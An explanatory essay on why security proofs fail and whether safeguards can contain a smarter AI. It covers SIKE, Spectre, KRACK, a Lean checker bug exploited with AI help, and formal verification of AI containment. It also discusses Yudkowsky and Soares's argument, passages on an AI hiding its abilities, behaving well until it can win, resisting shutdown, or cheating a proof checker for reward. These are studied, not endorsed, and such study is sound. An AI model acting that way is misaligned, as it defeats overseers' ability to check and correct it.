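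Proof checkers don't need randomness. Lean, a widely used one, has a small core program called the *kernel*, which checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. An invalid step is invalid whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote it. The defender still has to protect the kernel from errors and tampering, and make sure that the theorem means what people think it means.

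### How guarantees fail

People have nevertheless defeated systems that came with proofs, because a hardness assumption was false, the model omitted a channel, the implementation differed from the model, or the proof covered the wrong property.

**False hardness assumptions.** SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, designed to resist quantum computers. It used elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and *isogenies*, which are maps from one such curve to another. Each party followed a secret isogeny and published the curve it reached, along with where the isogeny sent certain points, which the other party needed to finish the calculation. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret isogeny.

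Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in less than an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. The smallest was meant to be as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key and the largest as hard as a 256-bit one, so the largest should have taken about 2¹²⁸ times as much work. The published version of the attack breaks the smallest in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The designers had assumed that publishing the extra points did no harm. Finding an isogeny between two curves without those points may still be hard.

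A *side channel* leaks information through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. Someone who times the replies can find the first letter in at most 26 tries, then the second, and so on. An eight-letter password can be found this way in at most 208 tries, instead of up to about 209 billion. A model in which the attacker sees only "right" or "wrong" leaves this attack out.

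The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central program that keeps other programs on a computer apart. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that it stops information from leaking between partitions that its configuration keeps separate. Their proof covers the actual 8,830 lines of C code. They assume a strong adversary made up of every ordinary program on the machine, all malicious and working together with full knowledge of the whole system's code. These programs can run any instructions.

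In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on processors. Modern processors predict which way a program will branch and start running the likely instructions early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched can remain in its cache, where later reads are faster. An attacker who causes wrong predictions and times these reads can infer secret data.

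Böhme says Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality, and uses it as an example of a property nobody knew they needed. That is a little unfair to Murray and colleagues, who had stated that their proof did not cover timing channels and argued that nobody could fully rule them out on modern commodity hardware. They also assumed that the hardware and compiler were correct. Spectre did not disprove their theorem, but someone who relied on seL4 to keep secrets on an affected processor without reading the assumptions could still have been exposed.

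Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has since tried to extend the proof to cover timing. Its *Time Protection* describes software that resets shared parts of the processor when switching between partitions and divides up memory that the partitions would otherwise share. Complete protection is impossible on present hardware, so the group's collaborators have designed a new processor instruction to clear the remaining traces. The proof is still under way, and the group calls timing channels the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems.

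A proof about a design doesn't cover mistakes in the program that carries it out. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, in the proof checker Lean. He had produced it with AI assistance for the launch of a company that uses a rival, verified proof checker. According to the developers' account, relayed by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a missing check in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested definitions. Lean's underlying theory was not at fault. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the false proof.

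The file also got past an older version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language, through an unrelated bug. The kernel never inspected the faulty expression, while nanoda inspected it and accepted it. The nanoda bug had been public for a week, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. In its release notes, Lean (2026) advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both checkers. Two independent checkers are still better than one, since a false proof must get past both, but a capable attacker can look for a pair of bugs that let the same false proof through.

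Other researchers are trying to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) does so for parts of the kernel, and the work exposed another bug that could have let false proofs through. Even a perfect kernel would not protect all the software around it. *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes two faults affecting lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof of correctness in Lean. One was in the supporting code that Lean programs run on, where a crafted 156-byte ZIP file could make the program write past the end of its memory buffer. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which trusted a size stated in the file without checking it.

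A program's mathematical model can also contain errors that the program itself does not. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports two such errors in libcrux, a library that implements the encryption standard ML-KEM. One formula in the specification turned a compressed 0 into 832, while the running code correctly returned 0, as the official standard requires. The proofs linking the code to the specification should have exposed the mismatch, but the default build skipped them even though the documentation listed them as complete. Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with CE Labs, the library's maker, which had just written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code.

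The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 had security proofs when the KRACK attacks appeared in 2017, but they proved the wrong property. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point and starts using a new key after the third. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again. Many devices responded by installing the same key again and resetting the counter that made each packet's encryption different. An attacker could block the reply to make a device encrypt different packets with the same stream of key bits, which is the mistake the admiral made with the one-time pad.

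KRACK doesn't require the attacker to learn the key. Researchers had proved the four-message exchange and the encryption secure separately, but not together. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, and found that KRACK broke none of the properties the standard required of the exchange, so those properties weren't enough to rule out the attack. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later gave the first model detailed enough to reveal the attacks, and the first argument that the repaired protocol meets its security claims.

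None of these four attacks revealed an error in the main theorem or required much computing power. A single processor core was enough to break SIKE, and a script can carry out KRACK. The attackers knew something that the defenders had missed, or did something that the model left out. Böhme makes the general point that an attacker can break the real system while every property of the model still holds.

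This is encouraging for defenders because the proof rules out every attack inside the model, however ingenious, and leaves a written list of assumptions to check. Murray and colleagues consider checking these assumptions much simpler than establishing the security of the whole system directly. The repairs to WPA2 and the work on time protection also show that people can extend a model after an attack exposes a gap.

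The pessimist can point out that the list may be incomplete or contain false items. Böhme cites a study in which Bognar and colleagues examined two small processor designs that came with security proofs. The study identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and demonstrated an attack through every one. A smarter adversary would presumably be better at finding such attacks, even though its intelligence is useless against Freivalds's coin flips. A theorem's value therefore depends on how well its model covers the real situation, which a theorem about the model cannot establish.

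### Formal proofs of safety for AI systems

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Some researchers want to apply it to AI, with two different goals. One is to prove facts about the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the program that decides which files the AI may open. The other is to prove facts about how the AI itself behaves.

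*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, focuses on the surrounding software. AI agents may do things that people cannot fully monitor, and may look for weaknesses in the systems they run on. A proof can remove a whole class of such weaknesses, whereas a patch removes one at a time. The main obstacle has been the labor required. The proof that seL4's code meets its specification took about 25 person-years, and Böhme counts some 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 9,000 lines of code. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that AI coding agents will greatly reduce this labor, but says that verification will never eliminate every risk.

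In principle, people can use proofs written by an untrustworthy AI to protect themselves from AI systems, provided that an independent program checks the proof and people understand the theorem. This works for the same reason that a weak checker can use a strong supplier.

*Containment Verification* (2026) seeks guarantees that don't depend on the AI's aims. Its theorem applies to a formal model of the software around an AI agent, not to the running Python program. The model leaves out timing, side channels, hardware and the interaction of concurrent processes. The theorem also covers only rules that can be stated in terms of the actions and events in the model. "Never delete a file outside this folder" is a good candidate, but "never mislead the user" is not.

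In one of the paper's experiments, the verifier accepted a specification whose safety condition placed no real restriction on the program. The proof was valid, but the actions the condition was meant to govern went unmonitored. The paper proposes an extra test for such empty conditions and recommends combining verification with sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

Proving facts about the AI's own behaviour is much harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but finds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It supports further work, in the hope of setting numerical limits on risk like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Nobody can define harm as exactly as an engineer can define what it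 means for C to be the product of A and B, and a proof about an AI's effects would also need a model of the people and machines it affects.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that a sound formal system that takes c bits to describe cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity much greater than c, even though nearly all long strings do. If it could, a short program could search through all the system's proofs, find the first string proved to be that complex, and print it. That program would be only slightly longer than c bits, so the string's complexity could not be much greater than c.

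*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* extends this kind of limit to safety. Some individual cases contain more information than a fixed verifier has the capacity to describe. Even unlimited computing power does not help the defender here, and the result applies to every sound verifier whose theorems a program could list.

Every verifier has cases it cannot certify, but the system somebody wants to build need not be one of them. Böhme mentions a similar result, Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. People still proved seL4 secure, partly because they could change it to suit the proof. Murray and colleagues gave it a new scheduler and ruled out configurations that would have leaked information. Engineers can also adapt the software around an AI to suit a proof, but they have much less freedom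 with a large neural network, whose billions of numbers come from training rather than from a design written with a proof in mind.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists named Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether an AI can get a false proof past the proof checker Lean. Max wins if, within a year, a false AI-written proof of a significant result survives at least 48 hours of attention from Lean experts and passes Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement of the theorem. Developers train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and Max expects some models to learn to cheat the checker instead. He also knows from working in computer security that attackers can exploit the physics of a chip, which no one writing a proof checker has in mind.

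Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating, but he still expects the experts to prevail. "A malevolent AI's options are not unlimited, after all," he writes. A proof that exploits a kernel bug still has to pass through Comparator as a file of plain expressions, which cannot run any code. Experts can examine those expressions with any number of tools, and a trick that fools one tool often fails against another. For instance, when someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

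Thomas admits that he has said little about false proofs that need no bug and work because readers misunderstand what the theorem means. Both men want the Lean community to be as suspicious of new formal definitions as mathematicians are of new axioms.

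## The argument that a smarter adversary defeats any countermeasure

Thomas can bet on the experts because he knows what a proof file can contain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody has comparable knowledge of what a superintelligent AI could do in the world, so people should not count on stopping one that wants to get past them. Yudkowsky built up this case from 2015 on, and Soares joined him for the 2025 book. Set out as four premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

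1. An AI whose aims conflict with its makers' aims will search for ways past a safeguard, so it doesn't have to stumble on them by chance.
2. It searches in the real world, which is a rich domain.
3. Defenders cannot list the strategies that a better searcher will find.
4. After a serious enough failure, the defenders get no second attempt.
5. Therefore nobody can rely on a safeguard that works by opposing the AI.

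The conclusion is that nobody can establish beforehand that a given defence will withstand the AI somebody actually builds. This is weaker than the claim that one adversary beats every defence, ∃a ∀d: ¬W(d, a). The defence might still hold, perhaps because the AI turns out to be weaker than people feared.

### A search aimed at the safeguard

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In it, Coral, a computer security professional, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to imagine a system that takes in one kilobyte at a time. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them, or one in 10²³⁰⁰, make the system do something its designer never intended. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the average wait for one of these is 10²²⁹¹ seconds,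 and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Ordinary use will never reveal the fault, but an attacker who understands the system may find it.

A directed search can do this because it uses clues. In the password example, the timing of the replies let the attacker guess one letter at a time. If Coral's system similarly revealed whether each byte was right, an attacker could find a particular harmful input in at most 256,000 tries.

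An attacker with no clues may fail to find a harmful input. A random guess is far more likely to hit a 128-bit AES key than one of Coral's harmful inputs, yet decades of directed search have found no practical way to recover such a key. Coral accepts that some systems could withstand any attacker. If a system has no way of misbehaving, Coral says, "it's not an arm-wrestling contest", and it doesn't matter if the designer has an IQ of 140 and the enemy 160.

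Amber thinks the problem is an opponent who is cleverer than the programmer. Coral says it is *optimization*, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. An AI can therefore threaten a safeguard without hating anyone. A robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so a thorough enough search for ways to get the coffee will also find ways to keep the robot on.

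In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky adds that developers cannot keep the useful part of an ability and leave out the dangerous part, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Someone defending a control proposal can't reply that future systems may not have harmful aims, because control proposals start by supposing that the AI's aims are bad.

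### The real world as a rich domain

Whether a domain is rich depends on who is searching it. Chess on paper has too many strategies for people to search, but players can make only legal moves. A match in a real room allows many other actions, and Yudkowsky lists some ways to win one: annoying the opponent, drugging him, bribing him with candy, switching the pieces while he isn't looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that he seems to have cheated.

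Even tic-tac-toe becomes a rich domain if the machine playing it can affect its surroundings. Within the rules, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But in Yudkowsky's example, the machine uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face.

The radio has a precedent. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to design a clock circuit, and the resulting circuit used transistors as a radio. The algorithm was much less intelligent than the researchers, but it tried designs that they would not have considered. An AI can likewise surprise people even if it is less capable than they are overall.

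Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. He proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless it can do little more than report which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. The chance of disaster may be lower, because a strategy nobody foresaw can still fail, but a one-in-three chance of uncontainability is far too high for a safeguard that works only if there are no surprises.

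### Strategies that defenders cannot list

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. By the same reasoning, people can't fully predict an AI that chooses actions better than they do.

People who can't predict a smarter adversary's actions may still be able to predict the result. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example. Its human opponent can't tell what it will play but can be nearly certain that it will win. The rules allow an enormous number of possible games, and Stockfish is better than its opponent at working out where they lead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AI systems get smarter, their actions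 in the real world will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

The analogy with the chess engine Stockfish shows that someone can sensibly predict defeat without knowing how it will happen. But whether defeat is likely depends on the starting position, since a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a weaker one. People are confident in Stockfish because it has a long record of winning from equal starting positions. No such record exists for a superintelligence facing a particular safeguard.

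Yudkowsky also describes *strong* uncontainability, where the AI uses facts that people don't know. The loser of a chess game can replay it and see what went wrong, but people might not understand this AI's strategy even after seeing it. For example, an 11th-century engineer asked how to cool a house might think of bringing in cold river water. If he saw a sketch of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think it would work, because he wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature.

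If an AI's plan depends on physics or psychology that people don't know, people can study the whole plan and still fail to see what it will do. This limits safeguards in which people approve an AI's plans before it acts. A weak checker can test a more capable system's multiplication because it knows the rules of arithmetic, but people checking this kind of plan don't know some of the rules it depends on.

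The evidence for this premise is partly historical. People from the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both were the same species, and Yudkowsky asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of nature. He also argues that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and that the psychological tricks people have discovered were often surprising.

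One weakness of the historical comparison is that getting from river water to air conditioning took many people a thousand years of experiments, and an AI behind a safeguard would also need some way to learn the missing facts. Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that a much smarter system would need less evidence. He cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. However, Go has fixed rules, so a program can practise it at full speed, which nobody can do with biology or politics.

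Yudkowsky accepts that learning from evidence has a limit, because one bit of information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But thirty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a billion, so this limit alone does little to reassure a defender.

Examples can't fully illustrate the premise, because people can anticipate any strategy that a person can write down. That also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the premise.

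### Only one attempt

The first three premises already hold for software companies. Attackers find holes that nobody foresaw, and the companies fix them and continue operating. Fixing holes after an attack stops working if a failure kills the people who would make the repair. *AGI Ruin* calls this the problem of the "first critical try" and describes it as the source of most of the danger.

Designers are much more likely to succeed if they can retry. If each new design has an even chance of working, ten independent attempts give them a 99.9% chance that at least one design works, compared with 50% for a single attempt.

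In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could succeed if it tried. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. They compare this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be safe as dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. People watching him in the town can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

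They consider several ways around the problem and think each leads back to it. Researchers could make an AI believe it has a chance to seize power and see what it does, but an AI gullible enough to believe this differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. Researchers could instead try to read the AI's thoughts and work out how it would behave with more power, but they would rely on an untested theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable. Several superintelligences could police one another, but this would also have to work the first time.

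Strong evidence from one setting can mislead people about another. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy the Earth if it fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have an immense record of correct predictions. But the laws fail near the speed of light, and the only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

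The premise does not require AI to improve in a sudden jump, because even gradual progress will produce a first system that could take over. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that sudden jumps are their best guess but that their case doesn't depend on them.

Critics reply that if progress is gradual, failures will grow more serious gradually too, with privacy leaks long before any catastrophe. Developers would then have had many chances to learn, even if they wasted them all. Critics also argue that a new setting does not always differ in ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

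Defenders of the premise answer that an AI with hostile aims would have a reason to behave well until it expected to win. This is plausible, but an AI that expected more powerful systems to overtake it might act early, and if people survived the attempt, they would get a second chance.

The fourth premise is true by definition for failures that nobody survives. The disagreement is about how much people can learn from the failures they do survive. Newton's laws and the machine in Australia show that the answer can vary from case to case, so answering it for AI requires evidence about AI systems themselves.

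### What Yudkowsky recommends instead

Yudkowsky allows that protection is possible. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build a safe superintelligence in six months. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he argues that developers are not on course to achieve even that.

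Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* divides the ways of making an AI safe into three kinds, using the example of an AI that suddenly gets internet access. A well *directed* AI uses the access for good because it wants good results and understands what will produce them. A *limited* AI leaves the internet alone because its programmers have not yet approved it as something to think about. *Opposing* the AI means trying to keep it offline even if it wants access, for example by disconnecting its computers and putting them in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The argument concerns only safeguards that oppose the AI, which Yudkowsky wants developers to build as a fallback.

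His reasons come from computer security, and the MIRI dialogue explains them with the problem of storing passwords in a file that an attacker might read. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk, but Coral replies that the attacker may be able to read the key too. Even seven keys in seven places would add little protection, because a trick that reveals the first two will probably reveal the rest.

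Coral would rather have the computer store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing the system will accept as a password.

Coral calls Amber's approach, imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time, *ordinary paranoia*. The *security mindset*, a phrase she takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, also involves looking for assumptions a design can do without. The design with hidden keys works only if nobody can read certain parts of the disk, and the hash removes that assumption.

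It also introduces others, since the hash must be hard to reverse, which is a hardness assumption, and the passwords must be hard to guess. Coral wants designers to write down such beliefs as plain facts with numbers. In her example, every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means roughly that a guesser faces 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The attacker's chance of success is then under 0.1%. She gets the trillion by assuming that guesses are at least a second apart, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

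This is a bounded adversary model, but it omits an attacker who steals the file of hashes and tests guesses on his own machines, where the one-second wait doesn't apply. At ten billion guesses a second, he would try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 31 hours. Because the limits are written down, anyone can find this gap with a little arithmetic.

The *omnipotence test* applies the security mindset to AI. The designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, then asks whether the program would do harm. If it would, the design has a bug, however unlikely those powers are. Yudkowsky compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the code even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years. An AI can pass the test by using unlimited power well, or by noticing that something strange has happened and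 suspending itself.

For example, suppose an AI might improve itself overnight. A designer could estimate how fast this would happen and make sure an operator can reach the pause button in time. Yudkowsky would instead have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, until a programmer approves. That design is meant to work whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. For the same reason, he prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones. With a list of permitted actions, an AI that discovers a new ability is not allowed to use it until somebody adds it to the list.

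These designs fail if the AI tampers with the measurement or the list, which is why Yudkowsky also proposes the *non-adversarial principle*, that developers should design an AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. They should not run a program that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find none, because it may consider strategies they never imagined. An AI with an off-switch should either want the switch to exist and not try to influence whether anyone presses it, or not think about the switch at all.

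After that, developers should still add physical precautions. Yudkowsky compares these to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no sensible plan accepts a meltdown on the grounds that the shell will contain it. If an AI does try to escape, its developers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was false.

Yudkowsky uses a bounded adversary for the second line of defence. When planning it, developers may estimate the AI's actual powers and assume that it cannot break the laws of physics. But he rejects a first line of defence that works only if those estimates are right.

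Nobody yet knows how to build such a first line of defense. Yudkowsky calls the non-adversarial principle a major open problem, because a capable search for almost any goal tends to include a search for ways to avoid shutdown. He and Soares conclude in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that researchers should not rush to make AI as capable as they can. They also doubt that companies would use strict precautions if they had them. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* address whether developers can just keep the AI in a box by predicting that the developers "won't".

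Companies are building powerful systems without a first line of defense that anyone can vouch for. That makes the quality of the second line more important, but the argument includes no estimate of how much protection it could provide. Arbital says only that an emergency power switch "might buy you a little more probable safety".

### Limits on what any intelligence can do

Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence doesn't help in every domain. No agent can surprise a competent opponent in tic-tac-toe as a pure game, so whether an agent is uncontainable always depends on the domain as well as the agent.

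He also accepts that well-understood science limits what any intelligence can do. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know how they arise from the physics of molecules, so they can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

His third concession is more speculative. The *Fermi paradox* is the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, even distant civilisations could have reached the Earth by now, so their absence is weak evidence that even the most advanced minds cannot do such things. This evidence bears only on very large feats, not on whether an AI could deceive its operators or break out of a computer.

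The first two concessions suggest a way to build safeguards that oppose an AI. The second premise is that the real world is rich, but designers may be able to confine the AI to a much narrower setting, a sealed computer with so few outputs that the AI could not exploit human psychology and had few interesting options left. Yudkowsky asks whether people could be, at best, closer to 20% or 80% confident that they had really contained an AI this way, and he leaves the question open. The answer depends on the details of the computer and its outputs, which the four premises do not mention.

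### The halting-problem argument

Another argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence comes from the theory of computation. It starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write a second program that applies H to its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so H cannot be correct in every case.

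Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this result from stopping to causing harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T stops.
4. A checker that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

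"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general. In practice, according to the paper, people would at best have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

The theorem is correct, but it is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) argues that similar reasoning would seem to make every program unpredictable. Yet anyone can predict a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical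 statement.

The order of the quantifiers matters here too. Undecidability means that no single checker is right about every program:

¬∃c ∀p: c judges p correctly

This is compatible with the claim that, for every program, some checker is right about it:

∀p ∃c: c judges p correctly

The second claim is trivially true. If one checker always answers "safe" and another always answers "harmful", one of them is right about any given program. Knowing which one is right is harder, because it requires a proof about that particular program.

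Such proofs can cover many programs. Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment to the "busy beaver" problem, one version of which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. The programs are *Turing machines*, simple models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape, and their size is the number of internal states they have. No algorithm can answer the question for every size. In 2021 the answers were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines were unresolved.

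Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and a proof checker verified the whole argument. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into an endless loop only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this result.

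Mathematicians have also built a 744-state machine that runs forever if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true, and stops if it is false. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the hypothesis. The proof has 17 million lines, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked every step with several proof checkers. The machine is therefore known to run forever, but there is still no general method for determining whether a given machine stops.

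The behavior of some programs still cannot be proved. For example, a 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. A designer who wants a proof of safety has to choose a program for which such a proof exists.

A checker can also decline to answer. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". A safety checker of this kind could approve only programs it had proved harmless. It would refuse some harmless programs, but undecidability would never force it to approve a harmful one. The positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues describe could therefore consist entirely of unnecessary refusals.

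Alfonseca and colleagues don't think that restricting the class of programs would help, because a superintelligence would need to run programs in general-purpose languages and take in the state of the world to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. But the seL4 proof covers ordinary programs that can run any instructions. Within its assumptions, it shows that seL4 limits what information can pass between them, and nobody has to predict what they will compute. HaltHarm can cause harm only because its second step has a harmful action available, and designers can try to remove such actions. CSER adds that designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

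CSER accepts that a complex AI system may still have consequences that nobody predicts in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk. That risk comes from the complexity of the system and the world it acts in, so it would remain even if some program could solve the halting problem.

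## Where greater intelligence wins and where it does not

The four premises imply that a smarter adversary wins, or at least wins often enough that nobody should rely on stopping it. How much smarter it has to be to win varies greatly between contests. A defender needs to know how large an intelligence gap a particular safeguard can tolerate, and whether the real gap will stay below that.

### The exchange under the omnipotence test

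In Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, designers imagine an AI that knows everything and can do anything, which sets aside the question of where greater intelligence wins. A commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* objected to this. Another participant calls him Paul, and he is almost certainly Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

Christiano considered whether a system with many interacting parts, or a world with many AI systems, had to stay safe even if one of them became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one. He didn't expect huge differences in ability to arise unnoticed by the AI systems that design new ones, so whether to plan for such differences depended on how likely they were.

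Christiano also anticipated that people would ask why, if the system fails at some large enough gap in ability, we should believe the real gap is small enough. He did not find this objection compelling where people can say fairly precisely which gaps are small enough. His claim is that the system is safe as long as g ≤ g*, where g is the gap in ability between one part and the parts that keep it in check, and g* is the largest gap at which the checks still work. Showing that the system fails when g is infinite doesn't contradict this.

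Yudkowsky answered that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when subsystem A gets much smarter than subsystem B. He said the system should detect that A is getting too far ahead, then limit A or suspend itself, and he asked Christiano what mechanism would otherwise keep it safe. A third commenter pointed out that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

Christiano shows that failure at an unlimited gap is no evidence of failure at the actual one. But his claim depends on the value of g* and on the prediction that g will stay below it. Yudkowsky shows that designers need not rely on that prediction if the system can check g while running. His remedy still requires a value for g*, because the detector has to trip at a gap smaller than g*. The detector also has to measure A's abilities correctly, even if A is better at hiding them than B is at finding them.

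Both men therefore need somebody to measure g*. For most real tasks nobody has, but chess players have come close.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the weaker one can expect to score this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A chess player rated 400 Elo points below their opponent has an expected score of about 9%. Unequal players can make the game fairer with *material odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

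In 2023 an amateur with an estimated Elo rating of 1100 played handicap games against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. In a normal game, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, Stockfish lost once in about fifty games, and without a knight it won every game.

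The amateur tried to avoid blunders and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and fewer pieces remain to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less than one would expect from its five points, because it sits in the corner during the opening, and by the time the amateur could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

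The amateur took the results as evidence that brains do not obviously beat brawn. Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent, because it chooses moves assuming the other side will reply perfectly. A player who is a queen down will lose to perfect play, so their best chance is to set traps for an opponent who makes mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* introduces the difference between these approaches with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option with equal probability cannot be exploited but will win only a third of the games against a person who always picks rock, while someone who has noticed the habit can win them all by picking paper.

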